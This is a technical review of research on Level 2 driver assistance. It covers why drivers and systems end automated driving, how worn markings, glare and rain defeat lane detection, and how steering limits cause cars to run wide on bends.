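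VLMs may also be better at describing a road than at recognising what is happening on it. In BATON, Wang and colleagues tested 12 models on identifying which of seven actions a car was taking from a few camera frames. They scored the answers with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each action and averages the results, so that rare actions count as much as common ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with 0.362, and GPT-4o scored 0.303, while guessing would score about 0.14. A model trained on the group's own front-camera video reached 0.592. Stronger VLMs have since appeared and would probably do better, but GPT-4o's good results on weather and lane markings don't show that it can reliably identify why a driver braked.

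### Looking for the cause in other road users

Companies that test driverless cars have a similar problem sorting takeovers. They want to train their software on its mistakes, but safety drivers also step in when the software has done nothing wrong. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to automatically identify the takeovers that can help improve the driving policy, the part of the software that decides how the car moves. The method tries to filter out casual interventions and those caused by something other than the policy, such as a perception system that missed an obstacle.

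Their method looks for behaviour that the policy seldom met in training. It works as follows:

1. Train a prediction model on the road users that the policy encountered in its training.
2. For each road user near the car, generate 1,000 possible positions one second ahead and fit a probability distribution to them.
3. Compare the distribution with where that road user actually went. If the probability is below 0.01%, treat the movement as outside the policy's experience.
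4. Apply this test to the recording before the disengagement. The first unusual movement by a road user marks the start of the reason for the disengagement. If there is none, classify the disengagement as casual or unrelated to the policy.

In one case, the model predicted that a pedestrian would give way, but the pedestrian sped up. The method marked that moment, before the driver intervened, as the start of the problem.

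Zhou and colleagues drew on 2,843 disengagements from tests in Beijing and Guangzhou, and rebuilt representative cases in a simulator. The method correctly found no policy-related reason in 92.5% of 2,400 casual cases and 94.7% of 600 cases with a different cause. When they counted only road users within 20 metres, the share for casual cases rose to 99.7%.

The test cases were not real interventions, so these figures are less impressive than they look. For the 2,400 casual cases, Zhou and colleagues took frames from normal driving and treated each as if a driver had just taken over. For the other 600, they put rubbish on the road in the simulator and used a second planner, which could detect it, as a stand-in for the driver. Both tests measure how often the method finds a fault where there is none. A program that always answered "no reason" would score 100% on both. A fair assessment also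 needs the share of genuine policy failures that the method detects, but Zhou and colleagues give worked examples of these instead of a rate.

The training results are better evidence that the reasons the method finds are real. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt 100 cases of a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road and 100 of a vehicle cutting in, and trained the policy on fewer than 5% of them. When training used the reason the method had found, the policy passed 82% of the tests with pedestrians and cyclists and 81% of those with vehicles. When training used a plain replay of the recordings, it passed 55% and 58%. When training started from a random moment, it passed 49% and 50%. Starting from the disengagement brought almost no improvement, probably because the policy had already made its mistake by then.

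DRARL would be hard to apply to takeovers in ordinary cars. It needs the policy's training history, which carmakers do not give to outsiders. It also defines the reason for a disengagement entirely in terms of moving road users. If a car drifted because a lane line had worn away while nearby traffic behaved normally, the method would find nothing unusual and set the case aside as casual.

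## Who ends automated driving, and for what reasons?

Drivers end automated driving much more often than the system does, at least in ADAS-TO. Wang and colleagues found that the brake was the first input in 39.6% of the 15,659 clips, the steering wheel in 25.3% and the accelerator in 13.5%. Two inputs registered at once in another 7.9%. The remaining 13.7% are labeled "System", but these probably include some clips in which the driver pressed the cancel button.

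Many drivers may have braked simply because they wanted to stop, although Wang and colleagues take the large share of braking as a sign that drivers mostly slow down to reduce an immediate risk. More than half of the takeovers (56.1%) happened between 2 and 60 km/h, which is typical of streets with junctions and traffic lights, where drivers often need to stop. In the later version of the dataset, Wang and Zhou set aside 62% of the clips, mostly as turns, lane changes and stops.

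Most takeovers also look calm. The median distance from the lane centre was 0.158 m, well under the 0.25 m that the same research group treats as an anomaly. In the 5,543 clips where the car was closing on a vehicle that its radar could track, the median time to collision was 14.9 seconds and the median headway was 2.32 seconds, though in a small minority of these clips the car came much closer to a crash. Work on MIT's recordings also indicates that transfers of control between driver and automation do not happen suddenly, according to MIT AgeLab's *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research* (2026).

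The lane figure is better evidence about drivers than about lane keeping. Most of these drivers were not reacting to the car's position in its lane, so a few hundred cases of the car drifting badly would barely change the median.

### Reasons inferred from recordings

In *Takeover Context Matters*, Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) looked for types of takeover in MIT-AVT recordings of 16 men, eight driving Cadillacs with Super Cruise and eight driving Teslas with Autopilot. They found 739 takeovers with at least ten seconds of automation before and ten seconds of manual driving after, and measured how sharply the car braked, accelerated and turned in the ten seconds after the automation was switched off. Their software started with each takeover as its own group and repeatedly merged the two most similar groups. The researchers then inspected the resulting tree and chose how many groups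 to keep.

| Type | What the car did next | Super Cruise | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Carried on at highway speed with little change | 143 | 324 |
| Braking | Slowed strongly from near highway speed | 52 | 119 |
| Accelerating | Sped up from a low speed | 12 | 42 |
| Evasive manoeuvre | Braked and steered sharply at low speed | 7 | 25 |
| Right swerve | Steered far to the right at low speed | none | 14 |

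Normal and braking takeovers make up 86% of the total. (The Autopilot groups add up to 524, one short of the published 525.) Many drivers who braked were about to leave the highway, and half of the braking takeovers from Autopilot came within a minute of an exit or a minor road, on average 15 seconds before it. The share for Super Cruise was 42%, but that is only 11 of the 26 events with GPS data. About 40% of normal takeovers also preceded an exit, but they happened earlier.

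The accelerating takeovers happened in slow traffic, close behind another vehicle. Super Cruise had typically just slowed the car by 11.5 mph, and Yang and colleagues suggest that drivers found the slowing excessive. This is plausible, but they grouped the takeovers by the car's movements, so the drivers' reasons are guesses. They also treat the takeovers as driver-initiated but describe no step for removing cases where the system disengaged itself.

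In an earlier MIT study, researchers led by Pnina Gershon annotated 428 complete Super Cruise disengagements by 14 drivers. They classed the driver-initiated ones as strategic, manoeuvre or control decisions, according to *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024). These classes come from a standard model of driving. Strategic decisions concern the trip, such as which exit to take; manoeuvre decisions concern the traffic, such as whether to overtake; and control decisions concern steering and speed from moment to moment. Yang and colleagues place their normal and braking takeovers in the strategic and manoeuvre classes. *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (Dalgaard, 2021) reports that transitions of control came about ten times a trip in Gershon's study and were mostly not responses to danger.

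### Reasons that drivers gave

Schwager and colleagues, most of whom work at Porsche, asked drivers why they intervened. Seventeen employees who already knew the company's predictive cruise control commuted with it for a week. This Level 1 function chose the speed based on maps, road signs and the vehicle ahead, while the driver steered. After each intervention, the drivers recorded a voice note describing the situation, what they had done and why, and what they had wanted the car to do.

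The 17 drivers intervened 3,335 times in 92.8 hours of driving, or once every 1.7 minutes. With each driver weighted equally, 53.7% of interventions came from personal preference, such as wanting to take a roundabout faster. Another 27.7% came from traffic situations the function was not designed to handle, mostly give-way junctions and red lights, and 12.3% corrected wrong map or sensor information.

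These interventions include changes to the set speed with a lever, which leave the automation on, so not all of them are takeovers. Such changes on straight roads alone account for about a fifth of the interventions. The drivers also had no automated steering to correct, so the shares may be quite different for a Level 2 system.

Drivers who intervened more often per minute tended to be less satisfied with the function. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.60. It was −0.53 for interventions in situations the function was meant to handle and −0.32 for interventions in other situations, which was not statistically significant. Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers are more lenient about situations for which the function was not designed. With only 17 drivers, the difference between these two correlations could easily be due to chance. The interventions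 also may not cause the dissatisfaction, since drivers who dislike the function may intervene more.

*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) reports interviews about Level 2 driving with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot. Most also used Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, which steers on city streets as well as highways. Their reasons for disengaging fell into 35 categories, several of which would not show up in a log. Some people switched the system off because a passenger was uncomfortable, or because they feared that its hesitation would anger the driver behind. One saw a woman with a dog at a corner and switched it off to avoid the embarrassment of a clumsy turn. Others tested each software update on the same stretch of road and gave up on the update if it performed badly.

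A frequent reason for taking over, with 138 mentions, was that the driver expected the automation to fail. These takeovers don't fit well into either the planned or the forced category, because once the driver acts, no one can find out whether the prediction was right. One interviewee took over in a turn, and the passenger thought the car "would have turned, but it looked scary".

Nordhoff's counts are a rough guide to what owners talk about. Software searched the transcripts for words about a reason within ten words of words about a disengagement, so one talkative owner could add many mentions. The largest count, 186 for miscellaneous turns, may include mentions of "turning off" the system. The sample was 91% male and came from online communities of Tesla enthusiasts.

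### When the system asks the driver to take over

Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) studied disengagements that Super Cruise initiated. Fourteen drivers each used a Cadillac CT6 for a month, and together they covered 5,514 miles with the system on. Software flagged possible disengagements in the CAN data, and trained coders checked them on video. The coders confirmed 265, or about one every 21 miles. The detailed analysis covered the 187 in which Super Cruise had been on for at least ten seconds and the video showed the driver's eyes and hands.

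Before the request to take over, drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time. Most had at least one hand back on it within 1.5 seconds. Drivers who had been hands-free took 2.4 seconds to take over the steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those who already had a hand on the wheel. At 108 km/h, a car travels 18 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. Super Cruise keeps steering until the driver does, but a system that stopped steering immediately would leave the car unsteered until the driver took over.

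Drivers took longer to return their attention to the road than to resume steering. The median share of glances at the road fell from 91% in the ten seconds before the request to 69% in the ten seconds after, and drivers looked more at the instrument panel. Their longer looks at the road shortened from 6.6 seconds to 1.8, and their attention to the road began to recover only after 6.1 seconds. Gershon and colleagues think that drivers were searching the display for the cause of the disengagement or the state of the system. If so, a clearer display could help them look back at the road sooner. Drivers had resumed steering by the time their attention began to recover, so a study that timed only steering would have counted the handover as complete while they were still looking back and forth.

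In 89% of the analysed events, Super Cruise returned steering to the driver but left adaptive cruise control on. ADAS-TO's rule would miss these events because cruise control stayed on, and Gershon's earlier set of 428 complete disengagements would also exclude them. Both sources probably understate how often a system returns steering to the driver.

Data from a larger fleet also make the system's part look bigger. In *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues followed 5,829 customers' vehicles from the 2021 model year for ten months through GM's built-in data connection. Drivers switched Super Cruise on 422,459 times and covered 2.8 million miles with it. The system issued 248,883 takeover requests, about one every 11 miles. If each request ended a different session, the system prompted 59% of session endings, over four times the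 "System" share in ADAS-TO. That is the upper limit, so at least 41% of sessions ended without a request.

The claim that drivers choose most disengagements is therefore safer for the mix of cars in ADAS-TO than for Super Cruise, which works only on mapped roads and must hand back control where they end. A takeover request also does not necessarily mean that the camera lost the lane, since LeBlanc and colleagues note that requests had many causes, including inattention. Almost half of the sessions included at least one reminder to watch the road, although drivers responded before it became a takeover request 90% of the time. In 19 cases, the driver did not respond and the vehicle stopped in its lane.

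### Rates that count different things

AAA, an American motoring organisation, tested five cars in heavy traffic and counted "notable events", which are situations that the testers judged the system had failed to handle, whether or not it disengaged (AAA Mountain West Group, 2025). AAA's *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) reports 533 of these events, or one every 3.2 miles. The most common were poor responses to vehicles cutting in (199) and poor lane centring (151). The lane centring or adaptive cruise control switched off in only 57 events, so a log of switch-offs would have left out nearly nine-tenths of what the testers considered failures.

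AAA's *Active Driving Assistance* (2025) reports one notable event every nine minutes. Testers intervened in 84.6% of these events, or about once every 11 minutes, not every nine minutes as the headline states.

Systems that require hands on the wheel had a notable event every 2.3 miles, compared with every 7.2 miles for hands-off systems. AAA (2025) reports in the full study that the hands-off systems also prompted drivers to put their hands on the wheel every 5.5 miles. Counting these prompts would suggest that the systems needed the driver more often than they failed.

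| Source | What counts as an event | Average distance between events |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | The system fails to handle heavy traffic | 3.2 miles |
| AAA | A hands-off system asks for hands on the wheel in heavy traffic | 5.5 miles |
| LeBlanc and colleagues | Super Cruise issues a takeover request | 11 miles |
| Gershon and colleagues | Super Cruise initiates a disengagement, confirmed on video | 21 miles |

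Trip length can change a rate just as much. Every trip with automation includes at least one disengagement, if only because the trip ends. In a fleet of 47 vehicles that the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute followed, Level 2 features were on for an average of 7.2 minutes in trips of 22.8 minutes (Perez, Terranova and colleagues, 2024, *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*). One disengagement per trip is then 8.3 per hour of assisted driving, even if the system never fails. The 27 drivers in *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) averaged 60 assisted miles per trip, so at motorway speeds one disengagement per trip would be about one per hour.

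### Trust and habit

In a survey of 628 regular users of partial automation, 76% agreed that they disengage it when they do not trust it, 68% when driving is fun, and only 22% when they notice that they are getting sleepy (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2023, *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*). The survey did not measure how many disengagements each reason causes.

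People who trusted their system more were somewhat less likely to switch it off for seeming unnecessary or distracting, and they used it more. Growing trust can therefore lower disengagements per hour of use while raising the total.

Where and when people use the system also affects the number of disengagements. Drivers in LeBlanc and colleagues' study were more likely to use Super Cruise in free-flowing traffic, outside cities and when it was not raining. Their odds of using it were 2.1 times as high in fully free-flowing traffic as when traffic flowed freely half the time. An owner who becomes confident enough to use it in rainy rush-hour traffic may see more disengagements even if the software has not changed.

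Fewer takeovers can also mean that drivers are paying less attention. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that, over a month, 20 volunteers took both hands off the wheel more often and fiddled more with electronics as their trust grew. The design of the override also matters, since a later IIHS study found that drivers used to systems that switch off when the driver steers were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations.

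Drivers differ widely even within one study. The 14 drivers whom Gershon and colleagues followed had between 0 and 52 system-initiated disengagements each. In the Porsche study, six of the 17 drivers made over 80% of the interventions to brake later for a lower speed limit.

Suppose a driver takes over 50 times in 1,000 km, and two of those takeovers happen because lane keeping has failed. An update that halves the failures lowers the count to 49. If the driver instead stops taking over before ten bends that the car could always handle, the count falls to 40, even though the software has not improved.

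## Which lane markings, light and weather defeat lane detection?

A camera detects a lane line mainly by the difference in brightness between the paint and the road. Worn paint, pale concrete, low sun and a film of water all reduce that difference. Other conditions leave the line visible but add something that resembles one, such as a strip of sealant. Most published figures describe only the moments when lane keeping failed, so it is hard to work out how much each condition raises the risk of failure.

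### How a line disappears

Contrast compares the luminance of the line, meaning the light it sends towards the camera, with that of the road beside it:

contrast ratio = luminance of line / luminance of road

Suppose that in daylight fresh white paint reflects 60% of the light, worn paint 35%, dark asphalt 10% and pale concrete 30%. On asphalt, wear lowers the ratio of the paint's brightness to the road's from 6 to 3.5, and the line is still obvious. On concrete, wear lowers the ratio from 2 to about 1.2. At a ratio of 1 the paint and road would be equally bright, so the line nearly disappears. Wear also removes paint in patches, so the software has to join up fragments.

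In the case described earlier, a car drifted 0.8 m left of centre beside a truck before its driver took over. Wang and colleagues attribute the drift to white markings on white pavement, which the software could not tell apart.

At night, the headlamps supply most of the light. Ordinary paint scatters it in all directions, so little returns to the car. Road crews add small glass beads, which send light back towards its source. Retroreflectivity measures how well a marking does this. It equals the marking's luminance divided by the light falling on it, in millicandelas per square metre per lux, or mcd/(m²·lx). Traffic gradually knocks the beads out, so a line that looks white in daylight can be almost invisible at night.

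Rain reduces the light that glass beads in lane markings return to the car. A bead focuses light onto its back surface because glass bends light much more than air does. Water bends light nearly as much as glass, so a bead under a film of water focuses poorly. The film also reflects the headlamp beam forwards, away from the car, and reflects the sky or oncoming headlamps into the camera. Spray from other vehicles can hide whatever is still visible of the line.

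Glare from low sun can push both the lane line and the road past the maximum brightness a camera pixel can record. Both then appear the same white in the image, and software cannot recover the difference. A shorter exposure helps with bright areas but makes shaded ones darker, which is a problem at the mouth of a tunnel, where the camera sees both at once.

Snow covers lane markings. A camera may still detect kerbs, wheel tracks or the vehicle ahead, but none of these reliably marks the edge of a lane.

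### Lines that are not lane markings

Some errors occur when lane detection mistakes other features of the road for lane markings. *Automated Vehicle and Pavement Marking Evaluation in Connecticut* (Shaon, Orlova and Jackson, 2024) compared the road with the lane display on the dashboards of production cars and found that the cars had detected a pavement joint and a raised kerb as lane markings. Repairs, the remains of old markings, seams between strips of asphalt and the edges of shadows can have the same effect, since they may run along the road much as a lane line does. In low sun, smooth black sealant can shine more brightly than worn white paint.

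The cars also lost real lines for reasons that had little to do with wear. Detection failed where a line changed from yellow to white or from solid to dashed, where the lane was unusually wide, and where an object lay on the paint. In one case, detection took three seconds to return, long enough for a car at 50 mph to travel 67 m.

A false line is harder to guard against than a missing one, because perception confidence may stay high.

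### What OpenLKA's failures have in common

Wang and colleagues studied on-road failures by selecting the parts of OpenLKA where the car deviated by more than 0.25 m or lane keeping disengaged. They count any disengagement or any deviation above 0.65 m as a critical failure. The leading single factors were faded markings, low contrast between line and pavement, and sharp bends. Faded markings also often coincided with poor light, bad weather or a complicated road layout, and Wang and colleagues conclude that these combinations make failure much more likely.

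Wang and colleagues attribute more than 60% of the disengagements recorded in the OpenLKA dataset to poor visibility. However, the chart they cite shows the causes of failures, which include both drifts and disengagements, so the figure is best read as a rough share of OpenLKA's failures. It does not mean that poor visibility causes 60% of takeovers in ordinary driving, where most drivers take over to brake for a junction or turn off the road.

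The definition of failure also doesn't exclude cases where the driver switches the system off on purpose. If a driver switches it off to take an exit with faded markings, the event can count as a critical failure on faded markings. Such cases should be rarer among the Tampa drivers than in everyday driving, because they were told to leave the system on.

The deviations come from openpilot's estimate of where the lines are, which is noisiest when the lines are hard to see, so some of the apparent drifting on poor markings may be error in the estimate. A case like the one with the truck is more convincing because the driver had to act, but a deviation of 0.3 m alone doesn't show that the driver had to.

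### From a share of failures to a risk

A condition's share of failures depends partly on how often the test route had that condition, so even a perfectly measured share would not show how dangerous the condition is. An odds ratio accounts for this by comparing how common the condition was during failures with how common it was during normal driving.

Suppose there are 1,000 clips of failures and 1,000 clips of normal driving:

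| | Failures | Normal driving |
|---|---|---|
| Condition present | 300 | 100 |
| Condition absent | 700 | 900 |

The odds of the condition are 300 to 700 among failures and 100 to 900 in normal driving. The odds ratio is

(300 / 700) / (100 / 900) ≈ 3.9

so the condition is strongly associated with failure. If it had been present in 300 of the normal clips as well, the odds ratio would be 1, and knowing that the condition was present would not help to predict a failure. Yet in both cases a chart of failures would show the same 30%.

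An odds ratio also has the advantage of not depending on how many normal clips the analyst collects. With 5,000 normal clips, 500 of them showing the condition, the ratio would still be 3.9.

Besides their set of failures, Wang and colleagues drew a similarly sized random sample of normal lane keeping, in which the car stayed centred and the system stayed on. But they ranked factors and combinations only by their shares of the failures. If they published the same shares for the normal sample, readers could calculate a simple odds ratio for each condition.

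That odds ratio would need careful reading, because the normal clips equal the failures in number but aren't matched to them by road, car, speed or weather. If worn paint is common on winding rural roads, a simple comparison will make the paint appear responsible for some failures that the bends caused. Many clips may also come from the same stretch of road, which would make them less informative than the same number of clips from different roads. Labelling errors would distort the ratio too, usually pulling it towards 1 if they are equally common in both samples.

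Reading an odds ratio of 3.9 as "3.9 times as likely" would also overstate the risk of failure, because the two are close only when failures are rare. OpenLKA's failure set is about 82 hours, roughly a fifth of the dataset's 389. If a fifth of all clips in the example above were failures, 43% of clips with the condition would be failures, compared with 16% of the others, making failure 2.6 times as likely with the condition.

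Wang and colleagues did include normal driving when they trained a model to predict whether lane keeping would work normally, drift or disengage. The most useful predictors were road curvature and the condition of the markings, followed by weather and lighting. This is better evidence than the shares of failures because the model was trained to distinguish failures from successes. However, a predictor's importance measures how much the model's predictions depend on it, not how much it raises the risk.

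Adjusting for other conditions can change the results considerably. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 car models, all from OpenLKA's failure set. They counted the seconds in which openpilot's confidence in the lane line was below 0.5, then adjusted for lighting, wet surfaces, junctions, traffic, speed and bends. The unadjusted odds ratios in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

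| Markings | Seconds with low confidence | Odds ratio against clear markings | After adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8% | 1 | 1 |
| Low contrast | 18% | 2.5 | 1.31 (0.98–1.75) |
| Faded | 13% | 1.7 | 1.31 (0.79–2.19) |
| Hidden from view | 24% | 3.6 | 0.82 (0.34–2.00) |

Of the marking conditions, hidden markings had by far the highest odds of low confidence before adjustment, but adjustment removed the association. This may be because hidden markings occur mostly where detection is already difficult, such as on slow city streets. Speed had a much stronger association, with the odds of low confidence 85% lower when speed was about 30 km/h higher. All three adjusted intervals for markings include 1, so these data do not establish that any of the marking conditions matters on its own.

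Yang and colleagues' results do not show that poor markings are harmless either, because the failure set contains only clips in which the car drifted or lane keeping disengaged. Where the markings were clear, something else was often responsible, such as a tight bend. The analysis therefore compares poor markings with unusually difficult driving on good ones, which probably makes poor markings look less harmful than they are. Including the normal clips in the analysis would largely solve this problem.

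### Tests on measured markings

Controlled tests avoid some of these difficulties because researchers can measure the markings and then drive the same camera over them in different conditions. Yang and colleagues report that tests on tracks and instrumented roads, including a 2021 study of commercial lane departure warning systems by Re and colleagues, found that retroreflectivity, contrast and rainfall all affect detection. US federal researchers have staged drives with worn markings and disappearing road shoulders in rain and snow, and a 2024 project for Minnesota used the condition of markings to assess whether roads were ready for automated vehicles. These tests support the physical explanation of OpenLKA's failures, but because they are staged, they cannot show how often drivers meet each condition.

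Shaon and colleagues describe an earlier American project that tested white and yellow markings of varying retroreflectivity in eight combinations of light and moisture. It used two vehicles with aftermarket cameras from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. The cameras had consistently high confidence only when the markings contrasted enough with the pavement next to them.

The same team then compared lines 4 inches (10 cm) and 6 inches (15 cm) wide. The wider lines consistently improved detection on wet roads in daylight, a condition that had been difficult for the cameras. The American Traffic Safety Services Association, whose members include makers of road markings, paid for this test, so an independent repeat would be useful.

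In the largest of the newer studies, *Interaction of road, traffic and environment in the operational design domain*, Ghaderi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) collected a Mobileye camera's ratings of its own lane detection on 9,351 sections of ordinary two-lane rural road, in six combinations of light and weather. After adjustment for other factors, ratings were better with more retroreflective markings, wider lanes and higher speeds, and worse in rain, at night and on sharper bends. In most conditions, detection rose above low quality once the markings' retroreflectivity reached about 120–150 mcd/(m²·lx).

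The transition was less clear in rain and on sharp bends. A road agency can repaint a dull line, but brighter paint may help little where a film of water covers it or the lane curves quickly out of view. Ghaderi and colleagues therefore separate limits that maintenance can ease from those set by the environment and the shape of the road.

The evidence on darkness is less consistent. Ghaderi and colleagues found lower quality at night, but in Yang and colleagues' data the odds of low confidence were slightly lower at night, with an interval that includes 1 (0.45–1.30). In Connecticut, one car failed to display the left-hand line in 114 of every 1,000 observations on a daytime drive along Route 12, and in 82 of every 1,000 on the same road at night two days later. Both results are physically plausible. Night removes sun glare and many shadows, and a line with good beads can stand out more against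 a dark road than white paint does at noon. A line that has lost its beads or is under water doesn't have that extra contrast.

### Does better paint mean fewer failures?

Shaon and colleagues report that the American manual on road markings now requires a retroreflectivity of at least 50 mcd/(m²·lx) on dry roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. That is less than half the level at which the Mobileye scores improved, so a line could meet the requirement and still be hard for a camera to detect. The requirement also doesn't cover rainy nights, when the beads work worst. Because retroreflectivity measures how much headlamp light a line returns, a white line on pale concrete could easily meet the requirement and still be hard to detect by day.

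Shaon and colleagues' own results suggest that many cars can detect lines close to the minimum. Most of the markings on their Route 12 site measured between 50 and 100 before repainting and were only about 3 inches wide, narrower than the standard 4 to 6 inches, yet the cars detected them most of the time. These results may still be consistent with the Mobileye study, because a dashboard shows only whether the system has found a line, while the Mobileye score also indicates how good the detection is and may drop well before the line disappears from a dashboard.

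Daytime contrast needs its own measurement. *A Luminance-Based Lane Marking Candidate Quality Assessment*, by Rathnayaka, Kim and colleagues, discusses methods that assess brightness, reflectivity and contrast directly, and notes that neural networks can need more data and computing power than small municipal projects have. On concrete, crews can restore contrast by adding a black border to white lines. Wang and colleagues recommend high-contrast, retroreflective materials and regular maintenance, especially on rural and quieter roads, where markings often deteriorate.

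The best direct test of such measures would be to drive the same road before and after repainting. Shaon and colleagues planned to do this at 16 sites in Connecticut with eight cars from different makers. Delays pushed painting at six sites into the following year, the final painting date at two others was unknown, and the team could fully process data from only five of the cars.

The researchers looked most closely at a 4.84-mile stretch of Route 12 that received its final paint on 1 December 2022. Retroreflectivity rose from 50–100 to 150–200 on the centre line and to 250–300 on the edge line, and contrast also improved. One car's failures to display the left-hand line fell from 114 to 49 per 1,000 observations by day, and another's fell from 91 to 36 at night.

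Results elsewhere were mixed:

| Stretch | Car and time | Left line not displayed, before (per 1,000) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 12, Killingly and Putnam | Vehicle 2, day | 114 | 49 |
| Route 12, Killingly and Putnam | Vehicle 5, night | 91 | 36 |
| Route 12, Plainfield | Vehicle 3, day | 52 | 0 |
| Route 12, Plainfield | Vehicle 2, day | 10 | 12 |
| Route 164 | Vehicle 5, night | 3 | 10 |
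| Route 2A | Vehicle 3, night | 136 | 211 |
| Route 2A | Vehicle 5, night | 84 and 48 (two drives) | 127 |

The published data allow 16 comparisons between two drives by the same car on the same stretch of road in the same light. Failures to display the left line became less common in eight comparisons and more common in five. In the other three, the car displayed the line throughout both drives.

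Most of these figures come from a single drive, and results can differ greatly between drives even when the paint has not changed. On Route 2A, before the repainting, Vehicle 5 failed to display the left line in 61 of every 1,000 daytime observations in June and 161 in August. That difference is larger than either improvement on the first stretch of Route 12. The later daytime drive on that stretch also produced only about half as many observations as the earlier one, so the two may not have covered the same length of road.

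Shaon and colleagues found no apparent relationship between detection and the markings' retroreflectivity, width, colour or contrast, but their study had so few repeat drives that it could easily have missed one. Differences between cars were clearer. By day on the Plainfield stretch, failures to display the left line ranged from 2 per 1,000 observations in one car to 54 in another, so new paint might help some drivers much more than others.

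The study also measured what the dashboard displayed, not how well the car steered. Fewer missing lines on the display should help lane keeping, but the study does not show that repainting reduced drifting or disengagements. Shaon and colleagues recommend that future studies collect data in the year before construction and again at least six months after it ends. Repeated drives on nearby roads that keep their old paint would help separate the effect of the new markings from changes in season, weather and traffic.

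## Why does lane keeping fail on curves, merges and splits?

A car can leave its lane even when its camera detects both lines clearly. In a planning failure, the software has usable lane lines but plans a poor path from them, as can happen where a lane widens or divides. In a control failure, the planned path is right but the car does not turn sharply enough to follow it. Faded or low-contrast markings can make either failure worse, but repainting the lines will not by itself prevent them.

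The order of events in a log helps tell these failures apart. If the system's confidence in a lane line falls before the car drifts, perception probably failed first. If confidence stays high but the car heads for the wrong part of the road, the planner is the likelier cause. OpenLKA's decoded signals do not include the factory planner's path, so Wang and colleagues have to infer it from the lane lines and the car's movement.

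### How much steering a bend requires

A car going round a bend accelerates towards the inside, even at constant speed. This lateral acceleration equals speed squared times curvature:

a = v²κ

Banking a curve by 5% reduces the lateral acceleration that the steering has to supply by about 0.5 m/s². Wang and colleagues assume that the steering motor's torque is proportional to lateral acceleration, so on a flat road T = Kv²κ, where T is the torque, v is the car's speed, κ is the curvature of its path and K is a constant for the car.

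The motor also has to build up this torque in time. Many bends begin with a transition curve, where curvature rises gradually from zero. At constant speed, torque must rise at the rate

dT/dt = Kv² × dκ/dt = Kv³ × dκ/dx

where x is distance along the road. The extra factor of v appears because a faster car gets through the transition sooner. Doubling the speed therefore requires four times the torque and eight times the rate of increase. In their first paper on the dataset, Wang and colleagues wrote the design formula with radius instead of curvature, which breaks down at the start of a bend because a straight road has an infinite radius.

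Suppose a flat bend has a radius of 200 m and a 40 m transition. Over the transition, curvature rises from 0 to 0.005 per metre, or by 0.000125 per metre for each metre travelled.

| Speed | Lateral acceleration in the bend | Rate of increase on the way in |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s³ |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 3.1 m/s² | 2.0 m/s³ |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 4.5 m/s² | 3.4 m/s³ |

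*UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), which covers steering equipment, requires carmakers to specify the highest lateral acceleration at which their lane keeping will hold the lane. For cars, this figure cannot exceed 3 m/s². Lateral jerk, the rate at which lateral acceleration changes, cannot exceed 5 m/s³ averaged over half a second. The example bend is within both limits at 20 m/s. At 30 m/s, the jerk is still within its limit, but the bend requires 50% more lateral acceleration than the rule allows. A system that complied would have to slow down or drift toward the outside of the bend.

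Carmakers can also specify much less than 3 m/s², down to a minimum of 0.8 m/s² between 100 and 130 km/h. At 108 km/h, a system at the upper limit could follow a bend with a radius of 300 m, while one at the minimum, which also complies, would need a radius of at least 1,125 m.

The version of the rule in the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 90/01* lets a system exceed the manufacturer's own lateral acceleration limit by up to 40% for two seconds, but never past 3.3 m/s². A 2020 proposal would have allowed systems to exceed the 3 m/s² limit by 40% when a bend's radius changed unexpectedly. The Netherlands opposed the proposal and its sponsors withdrew it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020).

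UN Regulation No 171, the newer rule for Level 2 systems, keeps the limits of 3 m/s² and 5 m/s³. The version on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, also requires the system to be able to adapt its speed to the curvature of the road. In the example, slowing to 88 km/h before the bend would be enough. Neither regulation binds cars sold in the United States, so the cars in the Florida tests may have had other limits.

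### When the car runs wide

On a sharp left-hand bend, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 drifted 1.2 m to the right. In a 3.6 m lane, that would put the side of a 1.9 m wide car about 35 cm over the line. The car's lateral acceleration rose as it turned, but not enough to follow the bend. Wang and colleagues think limits on torque or on how fast the steering angle can change may be responsible.

A steering motor is saturated when it is already applying all the torque it is allowed to. If a bend needs more, the car drifts outwards, and even a small shortfall has a large effect because the drift grows with the square of time. For example, if a bend needs 0.3 m/s² more lateral acceleration than the system can supply, the car drifts by ½ × 0.3 × t², which is 0.15 m after one second, 0.6 m after two and 1.35 m after three.

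Steering torque saturation could plausibly explain the Ioniq's drift, but a camera that detected the bend late could cause a similar drift. The clearest evidence of saturation would be a torque command that stayed at its maximum while the curvature was still rising.

When a car can barely steer sharply enough for a curve, it has little margin for error in detecting the lane lines. Wang and colleagues report that experienced drivers let lane keeping continue without intervening on a closed road with a sharp bend and worn markings. The car crossed into the oncoming lane and began to head off the road.

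### A formula that misses the large drifts

Wang and colleagues also fitted a straight line to data from the middle of many bends:

deviation (m) = −8.327 × curvature + 0.214

The line accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in these data (R² = 0.673). Its negative slope indicates that cars drift further towards the outside as a bend gets sharper.

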